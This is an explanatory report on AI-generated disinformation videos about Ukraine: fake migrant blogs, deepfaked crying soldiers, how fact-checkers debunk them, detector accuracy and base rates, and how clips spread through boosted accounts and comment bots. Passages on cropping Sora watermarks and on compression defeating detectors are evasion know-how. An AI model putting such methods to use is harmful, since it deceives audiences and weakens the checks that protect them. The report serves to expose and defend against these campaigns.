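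Znaj.ua predicted in March that Indians, Africans and Bangladeshis would populate the country. The experts it cited had only discussed possibilities and argued that Ukraine should have developed an immigration policy in the 1990s. Texty lists quoting out of context among the campaign's main techniques.

None of this required AI or a Russian editor. A frightening headline attracts readers, and the outlet can point to the more measured article below it if someone complains. The practice continued after the spring. On August 27, TSN put a headline beginning "The figure is striking" on its report that no mass influx from India had taken place.

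### How many foreign workers there are

Official agencies and journalists publish several different figures, and the word "permit" covers at least three different documents.

| What is counted | What it means | Figures |
|---|---|---|
| Work permits | Permission to take a job in Ukraine, whether or not the person ever arrives | Nearly 22,000 in 2021, about 4,500 in 2023, 9,582 in 2025, 2,495 in the first quarter of 2026 |
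| Residence permits for employment | Temporary residence documents for foreign workers, including renewals | 3,100 in 2022, 2,700 in 2023, 3,800 in 2024, 4,975 in 2025, 1,733 in January–April 2026 |
| "Migration permits" | Probably permission to settle permanently | 675 issued and 445 canceled in the first quarter of 2026 |
| Labor migrants in the country | An industry association's figure for foreign workers present | Just over 11,000 in 2026 |
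| All foreigners with temporary residence | Workers, students, relatives and others | About 189,000 in 2021, about 48,000 in 2026 |

The figure of 11,000 foreign workers is the most useful one for judging the blogs. Vasyl Voskoboinyk, president of an association of companies that recruit across borders, gave it to Kyiv Post. Turks are the largest group, at around 1,400, followed by Uzbeks and Indians at roughly 900 each. Bangladesh and Pakistan account for about 100 each. Large road-building companies employ most of the foreign workers.

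Voskoboinyk has a professional interest in keeping the debate about recruiting foreigners calm, but the official data are consistent with his number. Ukraine issued about 11,500 residence permits for employment from 2023 to 2025, and some were renewals for people already counted. About 25 million people live in government-controlled territory, so 11,000 workers would be roughly one resident in 2,300.

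Ukrinform, citing Texty, compared the fears of mass migration with 675 "migration permits" issued and 445 canceled, which is probably the wrong comparison. The Institute of Mass Information, which also cites Texty, calls the documents immigration permits, which in Ukraine allow a foreigner to settle permanently. A builder on a one-year contract would not need one. Ukraine issued 2,495 work permits in the same quarter, nearly four times as many. That is still a small number, but opponents can easily correct anyone who cites 675 as the number of new foreign workers.

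A work permit also does not mean that a worker has arrived. Nataliia Naumenko, head of the State Migration Service, explained in Dengi.ua's *Ukraine Reveals Main Source of Migrant Workers* that after getting a permit, a foreigner must still obtain a visa, enter the country and apply for temporary residence. This may explain why Channel 24 reported 599 permits for Bangladeshis while Voskoboinyk counted only about 100 Bangladeshis in the country. The Ternopil region, where people had asked about a wave of Indians, issued only 14 work-related residence permits in the first four months of 2026, according to SUD.UA's *Migration Service Reported Whether There Are Waves of Mass Appeals from Migrants* (2026).

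The work-permit series differ. NV's *Ukraine issues 3,800 employment permits in first five months of 2026* (2026) quotes the State Employment Service's deputy director, who gave 16,300 permits for 2021 and 7,500 for 2025, well below the numbers in the table. Perhaps only one series includes extensions. In both, the 2025 total was less than half the 2021 total.

Both also show growth. Permits roughly doubled between 2023 and 2025, and 3,800 in five months would mean about 9,100 for all of 2026, up from 7,500 the year before. So Ukrainians who think more foreigners are coming to work than two years ago are correct. But one claim StopFake tracked, that 4.5 million Indians, Africans and Colombians would populate Ukraine by 2030, exaggerates the scale. At the 2025 rate of 9,582 work permits a year, that would take about 470 years, even if every permit holder came and nobody went home.

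### The labor shortage, the draft law and the "10 million"

The fakes draw on a real shortage of people. Researchers who spoke to Kyiv Post said the labor market already lacked several million workers. Voskoboinyk said the population was shrinking by 300,000 a year even without military losses. Kyiv Post warned that it could fall to little more than 12 million by 2075.

Parliament's draft law No. 14211 is much narrower. It would simplify employment and temporary residence for foreigners who already want to work in Ukraine, in line with European Union rules. According to the Kyiv Independent, a single permit would replace separate work and residence permits, and EU citizens would have easier access to the labor market. The proposal, as both outlets describe it, contains no recruitment target.

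According to Ukrinform, the figure of 10 million was an expert's hypothetical estimate of the labor shortage, which propagandists presented as a government plan to import that many people. Treating the estimate as a plan assumes that foreigners would fill every vacancy and that the state had decided to bring them in. Ten million migrants would equal about 40% of the people now living in government-controlled territory.

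The government has been looking for workers at home as well. Prime Minister Yulia Svyrydenko presented a program to bring people over 50 back into the labor market, and women have taken jobs in construction and truck driving. Kyiv Post reported that making cities accessible to disabled people could add several hundred thousand workers. The outlet's researchers expected these measures to fall short. Former Deputy Information Minister Artem Bidenko added automation and the return of Ukrainians from abroad, but also expected some migration, mostly from countries such as Belarus, Moldova, Georgia and Armenia.

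### Whether the worry is homegrown

Ukrainians might well have worried about mass labor migration without any help from Russia. Some of the stories that spread in May were partly true. The Institute of Mass Information reported that companies in Cherkasy and Ivano-Frankivsk confirmed they were hiring migrant workers. The mayor of Ivano-Frankivsk, Ruslan Martsinkiv, said he opposed this but could not prevent it. Claims that a building-management company in the city would use Indian workers as cleaners helped trigger the panic.

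Psychologist Olha Dukhnich told Kyiv Post that Ukrainians were experiencing "demographic panic" as their nation shrank. She considered the reaction irrational but traced it to the war and a long history of Russian domination. People with relatives at the front also have an obvious reason to care who will hold the jobs when those relatives come home. The petition against the "mass recruitment of foreigners" passed the 25,000 signatures needed for official review. It asked the government to create conditions in which its own citizens could work, which, taken alone, is an ordinary demand in labor politics.

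Even the complaint about wages has some basis. Viral posts claim that migrants earn 35,000 hryvnias a month, about $800, while Ukrainians get 12,000. Kyiv Post calls this generally false but says that foreigners with specialized skills sometimes receive such offers, and that Ukrainians in similar positions often ask for twice as much. If so, the reasonable fear is that foreign workers will hold wages down, whereas the posts claim that they are paid more than Ukrainians. However, Channel 24 reported that hiring a foreigner costs an employer 25–30% more than hiring a Ukrainian. Both reports could be true if the extra cost comes from travel, housing or paperwork, but better wage data would help settle this.

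These worries concern the future and are open to debate, whereas the fakes depict an invasion that has supposedly already happened. A Ukrainian can oppose draft law 14211, or want far stricter limits on recruitment, without believing that the streets are full of Indians. Roman Osadchuk of LetsData told the Kyiv Independent that the campaign undermines the possibility of civil dialogue. People with reasonable complaints about wages now risk sounding as if they are repeating Russian propaganda, as do veterans who want an early ceasefire.

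The nationalities shown in the fakes also suggest that labor is not the main concern. Turks are the largest group of foreign workers, and the United Kingdom and the United States are on the Migration Service's list of leading source countries. The fakes instead feature Indians, Pakistanis, Bangladeshis and Africans, whom their makers can portray as visibly different, dirty or sexually threatening. Akash Krishan, a Ukrainian of Indian descent who has always lived in Kyiv, told Kyiv Post of meeting only two migrants from India, both of whom left in 2022. Krishan had not experienced discrimination, but strangers who believe the clips could mistake a lifelong Kyiv resident for one of the migrants they depict.

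The fear comes partly from within Ukraine, and so does much of its amplification, based on Texty's evidence. This does not rule out a Russian operation, since exploiting a worry that a society already has is a more effective way to divide it than inventing one.

### Ukrainians as emigrants and as unwanted migrants

Other fake blogs feature Ukrainians instead of foreigners. UNN's *Russia launched a new wave of fakes on TikTok* describes AI-generated selfie videos in which people who have supposedly moved to European countries walk through city streets, complain about life in Ukraine and urge others to leave. The Center said the videos were meant to portray Ukraine as a country without a future. They also complement the replacement narrative, since emigration worsens the labor shortage and makes the prospect of foreign workers more realistic.

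In Report's *Nataliia Naumenko* (2026), Naumenko put the number of citizens who had left since the war began at 8 million. Ukrinform's *Ukraine's Migration Service sees trend of Ukrainians returning from abroad* reports that Ukrainians made 1.36 million more exits than entries in 2025, but 17,000 more entries than exits from January to April 2026. The Ukrinform figures count border crossings, so one person may be counted many times, and they cannot show whether a video persuaded anyone to leave.

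In September the Center reported a fake "Ukrainian blogger" on TikTok who was an AI avatar. He spoke of unstoppable Russian weapons, Ukrainian retreats and an end to foreign aid, and he blamed the Ukrainian authorities for Russian strikes on Kyiv. The Center said his Ukrainian script was copied directly from Russian news, Ukrinform reported. He called Russian advances "liberation" and used Soviet town names that Ukraine had dropped. Whoever ran the account seems to have just translated Russian material, whereas the friendly Indian's script had to be written with Ukrainian resentments in mind.

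In similar videos in Poland and Germany, the fake foreigner is Ukrainian instead of Indian. In June, the Center warned about Polish TikTok videos featuring an invented young Ukrainian woman who had supposedly moved to Warsaw, according to prm.ua's *The Central Police Department announced a new information operation against Ukrainians*, whose headline mistranslates the Center's name. The accounts presented the videos as humor.

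The German clips, also AI-generated, are short comic sketches about privilege. UNN's *A network of AI fakes discrediting Ukrainians was discovered on German TikTok* gives the Center's examples. A schoolchild with a bad grade says "I am from Ukraine" and immediately gets the top grade. A police officer lets a robber go on hearing that he is Ukrainian. A train passenger without a ticket escapes a fine the same way and ends up driving the train. Viewers are unlikely to believe that last scene, so debunking it would seem pointless, but the sketch can still leave them with the idea that Ukrainians get special treatment. The fake Chernivtsi official made a similar claim to Ukrainians about migrants.

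## How the videos are made and how they are shown to be fake

The German sketches are so absurd that few viewers need a fact-checker to tell them they are fake. A 15-second clip of a soldier talking into a phone camera is harder to dismiss. Showing that it is fake requires some knowledge of how people make such clips and what traces each method leaves.

### Three ways to make a clip

A video generator produces a whole scene from a written description, a still picture or both. Its developers train it on many existing clips until it can turn random noise, step by step, into frames that fit the description. Small details, such as the shape of a badge, may change from one frame to the next, and lettering may come out as nonsense. The process also leaves faint patterns in the pixels, which people can't see but some detectors look for.

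The starting material affects how easily detectors catch a fake video. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used the Chinese model Wan2.2 to generate the same 1,830 scenes in three ways. Detectors trained specially for AI video caught an average of 70.5% of the fakes when the model was given only text, 42.7% when it was given a real picture as the first frame, and 28.3% when it was given a real last frame as well. Older types of detector did about as well as guessing, or worse, in all three cases. A clip made from a photograph of a real hospital ward may therefore be harder to detect than one made from a written description.

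Forgers can also put another person's face, or whole body, on existing footage. The room and the camera movement are real, and errors tend to appear where the new face meets the old body. In March 2022 a deepfake showed President Zelenskyy asking Ukrainians to lay down their arms, and Snopes' *Bad Deepfake of Zelenskyy Shared on Ukraine News Site in Reported Hack* (2022) pointed out that his head was out of proportion to his body. The method is still in use. korabelov.info's *"Draft-dodgers" and "people-hunters"* reports that Ukrainian monitors found realistic AI videos in which politicians and other well-known people appear to say things they never said.

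When a synthetic voice is added to real footage, the picture can pass every visual test, so the traces are in the sound and in how it fits the lips. According to prm.ua's *Russians use AI for fakes about the Armed Forces of Ukraine*, the Center listed unclear articulation and lips out of sync among the signs of AI in a TikTok clip of a man in uniform who alleged "massive non-combat casualties". Finding the original video is much better evidence. Ukrinform's *New Russian fakes about Ukrainian forces* describes a video of a soldier's funeral set to the music of a McDonald's commercial, an edit that may not have required AI. The soldier's daughter had posted the original, in which the mourners heard rock music.

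Some fakes are made without AI, using people in costume. Ukrinform's *Russian propaganda spreads deepfake on TikTok about 'friendly fire'* has "deepfake" in the headline, but the text calls the clip of a wounded soldier "a staged video". If actors played the scene, an AI detector could correctly label the footage real even though the events it shows were faked.

### The tools

Fact-checkers name OpenAI's Sora as the generator in Ukrainian cases, mainly because it stamped a visible logo on its videos. Detector Media's *AI-generated videos as a tool to discredit mobilization in Ukraine* describes Sora clips in which soldiers serve draft notices on infants or check the documents of pregnant women. The logo probably makes Sora look more dominant than it was, since clips made with other tools, or with the logo cropped out, lack that clue.

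OpenAI has since withdrawn Sora because it wanted to narrow its focus and the product was using a lot of scarce computing power, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). The website and app closed on April 26, 2026, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* set September 24 as the end date for the API, which let other software use the model. Whoever made the July videos could therefore no longer open the Sora app, but could still have used the model through other software, or used a different tool.

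The evidence for Chinese tools is thinner. *How AI-Driven Influence Operations Attack Ukraine* (Vlahčević Lisinski, 2026) cites an OpenAI finding that Russian-linked actors had used the Chinese model DeepSeek in influence campaigns. DeepSeek is best known for text models, which could write the script for a fake soldier but could not generate the footage of him.

Chinese video generators would be good enough to make these videos. When Liang and colleagues tested reviewers on clips from nine generators and settings, the reviewers did worst on two Chinese products, recognizing only 45.1% of the clips from Kling and 40.7% of those from Seedance 2.0 as generated. Anyone can download Wan, another Chinese generator, so no company can switch off the copies already in use, and a legal duty to label AI content would be hard to enforce on the people running them.

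### The crying conscript

Fact-checkers in several countries have examined the clip of the 23-year-old conscript. In it, a young man in a helmet sits crying in the back of a military vehicle. He says in Russian that he has been mobilized and is on his way to Chasiv Yar, a scene of heavy fighting in the Donetsk region, and that he doesn't want to die. *Video Does NOT Show Real Ukrainian Soldier Crying And Begging For Help* (Malashenko, 2026) traced a copy to a November 3, 2025, post on a Facebook profile that listed Moscow as its owner's city.

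Full Fact's *Fake video of Ukrainian soldier crying circulates online* identifies visible errors. The camouflage on the man's sleeve changes slightly as he brings his hands to his face, and a black button on his helmet turns from a flat shape into a sharp edge. DW's *Videos of crying Ukrainian soldiers are fake* (2025) adds that the helmet fits badly and doesn't match standard Ukrainian equipment. Myth Detector's *Video Fabrication Is Circulating, Falsely Showing a 23-Year-Old Ukrainian Soldier Crying* compares the helmet with one sold on Amazon for airsoft, a game played with replica guns.

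The sleeve and the button are better evidence than the helmet's model, because a real soldier might have bought his own helmet. But compression can smear a fine pattern in a genuine video. Lettering is stronger evidence, and Myth Detector's *The Video in Which a Ukrainian Soldier Asks for Help Is AI-Generated* reports illegible characters on the soldier's surname patch in another clip from the same TikTok account. Tuquero's *Does this video show a US soldier crying* found similar mistakes in a video of a fake American soldier, whose moles disappeared and reappeared on her neck.

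Facial expression is a less reliable test. Detector Media's *The fake video about the "disappearance of half a brigade"* reports that the Ukrainian project VoxCheck cited the expressions and movements of a "soldier's wife" when it debunked a clip about missing troops. But a woman whose husband really was missing might also look strange on camera.

**Factual errors.** Ukraine lowered its minimum conscription age from 27 to 25 in April 2024 and never to 23, according to DW. It was still 25 when Malashenko checked in August 2026. Since August 2025, Ukraine has also let men aged 18 to 22 leave the country (Maldita.es, 2025). The conscript's story is therefore false as he tells it, but that doesn't prove AI made the footage. An actor could have recited the same lines, or a real 23-year-old volunteer could have lied about how he joined the army.

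DW took screenshots from the clip and ran a reverse image search, which finds other places where the same picture has appeared. The search found hundreds of posts but did not identify the man. A facial recognition search, which looks for other pictures of the same person, then led DW to Vladimir Ivanov, a streamer from St. Petersburg who calls himself Kussia88. The Italian fact-checking site Open also identified him. Euronews (2025) ran its own search and wrote, a little more cautiously, that the face "bears a likeness" to a Russian streamer.

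Other clips from the account used the face of Aleksei Gubanov, a critic of Vladimir Putin who lives in New York. Gubanov told DW that someone had made them with AI without his consent. Ivanov had not answered DW's questions by the time it published its report, but he joked about the affair on Telegram. Stanimirova calls Ivanov a supporter of the war. But according to a Ukrainian database that DW consulted, he doesn't usually comment on the war, though he once said in an apology video that Crimea is Russian.

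This evidence does not show that either streamer took part, because a video maker looking for an expressive face could find hours of footage of both men online. The face search was still the strongest single check, because it identified a named person whom anyone can compare with the clip, where before there was only an impression that the video looked odd. A face search would probably fail to identify the bandaged man in the June TikTok video if a model invented his face.

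The clip seems to have first appeared on the TikTok channel @fantomoko, which has since disappeared. DW found dozens of similar clips on the account, showing supposed Ukrainian soldiers crying in military vehicles. Some had the Sora watermark. Full Fact reports that one soldier appeared to cry blood. Detector Media reports that other characters wore uniforms with the Russian flag, and that one held a Ukrainian flag near the Kremlin.

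An account that posts dozens of videos of weeping conscripts in the same pose is almost certainly posting fakes, though a single such video could be real. PolitiFact also recommends looking for this repetition in videos of fake American soldiers, and checking when the account was created and how much it has posted. Looking for repetition works even when the face is invented, so it is probably the most useful check for the July videos. It is less useful when a video has been reposted. Malashenko found an archived copy of the account, with the Sora logo on several clips, but did not find the conscript himself.

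**Detectors.** The detection service Sightengine gave Malashenko a 99% likelihood that AI had generated the conscript. The Kyiv Independent checked the same clip with another service, Hive. Detector Media's *Fake video of a Ukrainian Armed Forces soldier* reports that VoxCheck also used Hive, on a clip of a "soldier" who complained about his commanders and urged men not to go to war. VoxCheck had also traced that clip to an anonymous TikTok profile full of supposed soldiers and prisoners of war, which gave it better grounds than the score alone.

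SynthID is an invisible watermark that Google's AI tools put in the pictures, sound and video they make or alter. The European Broadcasting Union says that Google made checking for it widely available between late 2025 and 2026, and that heavy compression or editing can make it hard to detect. Finding the watermark is strong evidence that a Google tool made or altered the file, but failing to find it is very weak evidence that a video is real, because Sora, Kling and Wan are not Google tools.

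Visible watermarks are even more easily lost. *AI Fools Itself* (Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026) tested three leading chatbots on Sora videos without the watermark, and they failed to recognize them as AI-generated in 78% to 95% of the prompts. A viewer who asks a chatbot whether the soldier in a video is real may get a confident but wrong answer.

### The clip comes back

On June 8, 2026, seven months after the first debunkings, an X account posted a 15-second video of a crying soldier, again supposedly 23 and on his way to the front. *Videos of Soldiers Crying Posted on X Contain Disinformation* (ahmettulga, 2026), a post on a personal blog, reports that both SynthID and Hive identified the video as AI-generated.

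If this was the same clip, the SynthID result is odd, because the other evidence points to Sora. Someone may have edited the copy with a Google tool before posting it, or the blogger may have misread the result. The conscript's video may also not have been made with Sora, since nobody reports seeing the logo on it, though the logo appears on other clips from the account.

The clip appeared again on August 27, when an account on X posted a 59-second edit with a German caption. The editor had added dramatic music, scenes presented as Ukrainian officials grabbing men in the street, and a second crying soldier, whom Sightengine rated 92% likely to be AI-made. In November Stanimirova found the clip of the conscript in Bulgarian groups such as "With Russia Forever", where it could have reached more than 79,000 users.

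A recycled clip is the easiest kind to disprove, because a reverse image search finds the earlier debunkings within minutes. But viewers have to run the search themselves, and they cannot tell from a new caption in another language that the clip is old. A new clip from a new account, like those the Center described in July, has no earlier debunkings to find.

### How often detectors and viewers are wrong

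Laboratory tests overstate how well detectors work because they often use clean files straight from the generator. In *Reality Perception Gap*, Liu, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested 18 detectors on 10,000 videos, about 70% of them AI-made or AI-edited. They compressed each video between one and 20 times to imitate reposting on platforms such as TikTok, X and WhatsApp. When they set each detector to wrongly flag only 1% of real videos, none caught more than 15% of the fakes.

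Compression caused much of the detectors' loss of accuracy. Liu and colleagues measured performance as the probability that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random real clip, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means a perfect ranking. The detector that did best at the strict setting scored 0.93 on the uncompressed videos but fell to nearly 0.5 within five rounds of compression, which erased the pixel patterns it relied on. Compression hardly affected the detector with the best overall ranking, but at its normal setting that detector flagged 44% of the real videos as fake.

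Two detectors that analyze a scene's content caught far fewer fakes when the subject was war, crime, disaster, accidents or surveillance footage. Liu and colleagues attribute this to poor quality and chaotic motion, which real recordings of such events also have. Some of the other detectors wrongly flagged real clips as fake more often when the clips had ordinary camera flaws, such as a lens moving in and out of focus.

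Liang and colleagues simulated sharing in a different way, with similar results. Their specially trained detectors caught 46% of fakes in the original files, but only 1.4% after the team changed the video format, lowered the resolution and frame rate, and added a news badge. Adding just the badge after the format change lowered the detection rate from 29.9% to 14%. Adding a television logo, as the makers of the fake Chernivtsi video did, may therefore help a fake evade detection software as well as deceive viewers.

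These were research detectors, so the figures don't apply to Hive or Sightengine. Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026), in *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, tested both services and three others on 15 authentic photographs related to the war with Iran. Hive and Sightengine got all 15 right, while ScamAI declared six fake. But when the testers used AI to change what the photographs showed, Sightengine detected only five of the 15 altered versions. The test was small and used only still pictures, so the services could do better or worse on video.

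Human viewers are a weak backup. In Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026), *Synthetic Realities*, 87 untrained people judged 36 clips, half of them real, and were right 60% of the time. Average accuracy was 66.4% in *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* (2026). The volunteers in *DF26* (2026), mostly students at technical universities, recognized 74.5% of fakes from an older collection but only 52.6% of new ones, barely better than chance. The fakes seem to have improved faster than people's ability to spot them.

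Expertise may not help either. Liu and colleagues showed 22 clips to 212 undergraduates and 13 AI specialists, and the specialists did no better, though 13 people are too few for a firm conclusion. Hive promises "human-level accuracy" on its website, according to the Columbia Journalism Review, but matching human accuracy may not be enough to identify fakes reliably.

The test subjects also knew that some of the clips were fake and were looking for them. Someone scrolling past a video of a wounded soldier is not looking for fakes, so the error rate in a real feed could well be higher. Suspicion can also lead viewers to mistake real videos for fakes. In the study by Liang and colleagues, reviewers labeled real crisis videos as generated in 22.8% of their judgments.

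### Why one score is not proof

Even a detector much better than those Liu and colleagues tested can mislead, because the reliability of its verdict depends on what share of the clips it examines are fake. In a hypothetical example, someone checks 1,000 clips of soldiers with a detector that catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 2% of real clips.

| Hypothetical example | 100 of 1,000 clips are fake | 10 of 1,000 clips are fake |
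|---|---|---|
| Fakes flagged (95%) | 95 | 9.5 |
| Real clips flagged (2%) | 18 | 19.8 |
| All clips flagged | 113 | 29.3 |
| Share of flagged clips that are fake | 84% | 32% |

The detector is the same in both columns. When fakes are rare, the 2% of real clips it wrongly flags outnumber the 95% of fakes it catches, so about two of every three flagged soldiers are real people. In general, if *p* is the share of clips that are fake, *c* the share of fakes caught and *f* the share of real clips wrongly flagged, the share of flagged clips that are fake is *cp* / (*cp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

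Fact-checkers are usually in a better position than this because they don't pick clips at random. If half of the clips from a suspicious account are fake, the same detector's flags are right about 98% of the time. Most of that confidence comes from the choice of account. If a platform scanned every video from Ukraine, a larger share of its flags would be wrong, because most of the soldiers in those videos are presumably real.

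The result is worse with the best detector from Liu and colleagues, which at its strict setting caught 14.1% of fakes and flagged 1% of real clips. If 100 of 1,000 clips were fake, it would flag about 14 fakes and nine real clips, so about 61% of its flags would be correct. It would miss the other 86 fakes.

A score of 99% from a service such as Sightengine is the software's own rating of one clip, and it doesn't take into account how common fakes are where the clip came from. A second detector helps less if the same compression or blur misleads both. A researcher quoted by the Reuters Institute made a similar point about Pangram, which detects AI-written text. He thought it "pretty solid" at scale but was "extremely worried" about its use in individual cases.

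### When a real soldier is taken for a fake

Viewers could also wrongly dismiss a real soldier's complaint as AI-generated. *Your One-Stop Solution for AI-Generated Video Detection* (2026) uses the term "synthetic skepticism" for viewers' growing tendency to blame AI for any video they find suspicious. In an example from another war, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, posted a video of himself in a café to disprove rumors of his death. Blachez and colleagues report that users then circulated a Hive result that rated the video 96.9% likely to be AI-generated. Comparison with other pictures of the café confirmed that the video was authentic. A filter or light edit had apparently blurred the background and misled the detector.

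A Ukrainian soldier with a genuine grievance might also blur his background to hide his position. He would probably film on a phone, perhaps in bad light, and his video might pass through several apps before anyone checked it. Each of these things can make some detectors more likely to flag a real video as fake.

The fact-checkers and news outlets cited here do not document a case in which someone wrongly dismissed a real Ukrainian soldier's complaint as AI-generated. The closest case they document is a false accusation of staging combat. AAP FactCheck's *Ukrainian soldiers falsely accused of faking combat for sympathy* examined a clip of a woman having makeup applied beside soldiers, which social media users took as proof of staging. The Ukrainian combat medic who had posted the clip confirmed that it was behind-the-scenes footage from a music video.

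Russia's military also makes accusations of AI fakery. On July 18, 2026, its southern force said that Ukrainian troops had used AI to create a video of their flag going up in Kostiantynivka, according to Life.ru's *Развеян ИИ-фейк украинской армии якобы с флагом в Константиновке* (2026). In the same statement, the force called the recording staged, which is a different accusation. Life.ru, which receives funding from a Russian ministry, stated the claim as fact in its headline. If the video was authentic, this would be a case of real Ukrainian footage being dismissed as AI, though the footage was not of a soldier's complaint.

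A mistake by the Center would matter most with a video like the one from July, in which supposed members of the 120th Territorial Defense Brigade criticized their commanders. LB.ua reported that "analysis" had confirmed a deepfake, but its summary did not name a method. Nothing suggests that the Center was wrong. But a denial from the brigade would be weak support, because it would come from the commanders being criticized. Finding an original recording with different words, or a real person whose face was used, would be much better evidence.

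There is no documented case of the authorities dismissing a real soldier's complaint as AI, but this is only mildly reassuring. Such a soldier would have to identify himself to prove that he existed, and his commanders would then know he had complained.

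## How the videos reach people

Someone who posts a video of a fake soldier can stay anonymous and abandon the account if anyone exposes it, whereas a real soldier has to identify himself if he wants people to believe his complaint. The November 2025 clips of Ukrainian soldiers weeping or surrendering near Pokrovsk show most of how videos spread from such accounts to a mass audience. The news agency AFP examined more than 70 accounts that shared this kind of material in German, French, Polish and Slovak. It published its analysis with GADMO, a German-Austrian fact-checking network, as *Weeping soldiers, allegations of desertion* (2026).

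### From one account to many

Most of the videos started on anonymous TikTok and YouTube accounts that soon disappeared. One of the TikTok accounts was called "Orc from Kharkov", as if a pro-Russian resident of the Ukrainian city were running it. AFP thought this was a pretense, because Ukrainian authorities search hard for saboteurs and such a conspicuous profile would be very risky in a city near the front.

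A new account has no followers, so its owner needs another way to get clips seen. Euromaidan Press described one method, which Ukrainian investigators call "warming." In the first hours after posting, empty, stolen or foreign-language accounts give a clip hundreds of views and likes, along with comments that sound alike. TikTok and similar platforms tend to show a new clip to a limited number of users, then to more if those users watch to the end or respond. Early fake reactions can therefore bring a clip real viewers. Later, even people who argue with the soldier in the comments may help spread the clip. Outsiders can see suspicious reactions under a clip, but not how much they changed what the platform recommended.

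Another method is to rename a page that already has followers. StopFake found that the Facebook page Pravda okopiv had existed since 2021 and was called "Temporary laborer" until December 2025. People who had followed it under the old name could see videos of angry soldiers in their feeds without having chosen to follow a page about the war.

Other accounts then copy the clip. AFP found the Pokrovsk videos on Instagram, Telegram, Facebook and X, in languages from Greek to Polish. The soldiers often spoke Russian, and reposters added subtitles for each new audience. Some people hid the Sora logo, which shows that a video is AI-generated, by covering it with blocks of text or removing it with free online tools. AFP found many tutorials for this, especially in Russian. A copy may still show the original TikTok username, but once that account is gone, viewers can't look it up and see its dozens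 of other videos of soldiers weeping in the same pose.

Finally, channels and publications with their own audiences pick up the clip. AFP found such clips on Rezident, a Telegram channel that claims to have inside information from the Ukrainian government. According to Euromaidan Press' *Russia floods social media with AI-generated fake videos of “surrendering” Ukrainian soldiers*, they also appeared on a Russian weekly's website and in a Serbian tabloid.

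Ukrainian amplifiers could do the same at home, as Texty found they did with the migration story. They would not have to sympathize with Russia. The Institute of Mass Information's *8 out of 10 top Telegram channels in Ukraine post mudslinging content* (2026) reports that most of the country's biggest channels publish what look like smears of politicians and businesspeople. A video of a soldier accusing Zelenskyy of profiting from the war would fit in there, though the institute's finding concerns smears in general, not AI videos.

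It is unclear how much of this is planned. The Center saw signs of a coordinated network in the TikTok accounts behind the surrender videos, according to UNN's *A wave of fake AI videos about Ukrainian soldiers 'surrendering' is spreading*. But Pablo Maristany de las Casas of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches extremism and disinformation, told AFP that the accounts sharing the clips were mainly pro-Russian or friendly to Russia and did not necessarily show signs of coordination. Both could be right, since a small group could run the accounts that first post the clips while sympathizers repost them without instructions.

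### TikTok, Facebook and Telegram

Of the three, TikTok is the easiest place for a newcomer to find an audience, because its main feed is mostly videos from people the user doesn't follow. Short clips also suit it. Alice Lee of NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, told AFP that a fake three-minute news report would probably be too long to do well there. Anyone with enough accounts can try many variations and see which ones TikTok recommends. In mid-2024, Texty investigated a network of 2,000 fake TikTok accounts pushing a hashtag against mobilization.

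Facebook recommends videos from strangers too, but clips also spread there through pages and groups. When a member of a group for soldiers' families shares the video of the "wounded" medic, the other members get it from someone in their own situation. That may make them less suspicious than they would be of an unknown account. If the group is closed, fact-checkers are also less likely to notice the clip.

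*Digital occupation*, a study by DFRLab and OpenMinds, a company that analyzes influence operations, explains that Telegram has no home feed where users come across unfamiliar channels. A clip on a new channel may reach almost nobody until a larger channel forwards it. Someone without a channel can still reach an established audience by commenting under other people's posts, as the bots in that study did.

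These differences limit what a platform can achieve by removing the first copy. TikTok told AFP in November 2025 that it had deleted accounts that appeared to be behind the Pokrovsk videos, but it could not remove the copies on Telegram or X. The video of the crying conscript was still circulating in Bulgaria a year after it first appeared, although the TikTok account behind it was long gone. Sometimes there may be no first copy, because a campaign can upload the same file to five platforms at once. Removal would do more good in the first hours, before others have saved the clip, but fact-checkers have had the least time to examine it then.

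### Comments that look like public opinion

StopFake found thousands and sometimes tens of thousands of reactions and comments under the Pravda okopiv videos. Many of the commenters looked like bots. They backed the soldiers and called for retaliation, laying down arms and immediate "peace at any cost". StopFake concluded that this created an illusion of mass support.

StopFake did not say how many suspicious accounts it found or how it recognized them. Some of the agreement could therefore have come from real Ukrainians, including people the bots had encouraged to say what they already thought.

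The AI-generated street interviews themselves create a false impression of agreement. According to Ukrinform, the Center noted that they all looked alike and that every "ordinary Ukrainian" in them was pessimistic. A series of them therefore resembles a small opinion poll with a unanimous result.

The most detailed evidence on comment bots comes from a July 2025 study by OpenMinds and DFRLab. The researchers collected 2.9 million comments posted from the start of 2024 to April 1, 2025, on 110 Telegram channels, nearly all of them linked to Russian-occupied parts of Ukraine. They identified 3,634 accounts that behaved like bots and had written 96,684 of those comments. After adding more channels from the occupied territories, they had 316,790 bot comments to analyze.

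They looked mainly for accounts that posted unusually often or repeated the same comment, especially when several accounts used identical words. Other signs supported the identification:

- Few accounts had a profile photo, and some of the photos didn't match the name.
- Many usernames were random strings of Latin letters, and the displayed name sometimes changed from a woman's to a man's.
- Comments averaged 120 characters, longer than those of real users, and often contained odd phrasing that suggested a language model had written them.

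Posting times did not help identify the bots, because they posted at much the same hours as real people. Identical wording is also becoming a less reliable sign of a bot. About a third of the 316,790 comments were unique, and the researchers say operators often use language models to turn one message into hundreds of versions.

The bots posted an average of 84 comments a day in the occupied-territory channels. One account, active only on May 11, 2024, wrote 1,391 comments in 65 channels and chats that day, about one every 36 seconds. When accounts vanished, others replaced them. After 124 accounts stopped posting on September 3, 2024, 159 new ones became active within three days.

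These numbers are large, but the bots wrote only about 3% of the comments in the original 110 channels. That is a minimum, since quieter bots would have escaped detection and Telegram may have removed others before the researchers collected the data. The share could be far higher under a single post. In one example, bot-like accounts wrote five of the six comments, so the community would have looked nearly unanimous to a reader. The researchers call this effect "manufacturing consensus", a term from the scholar Samuel Woolley.

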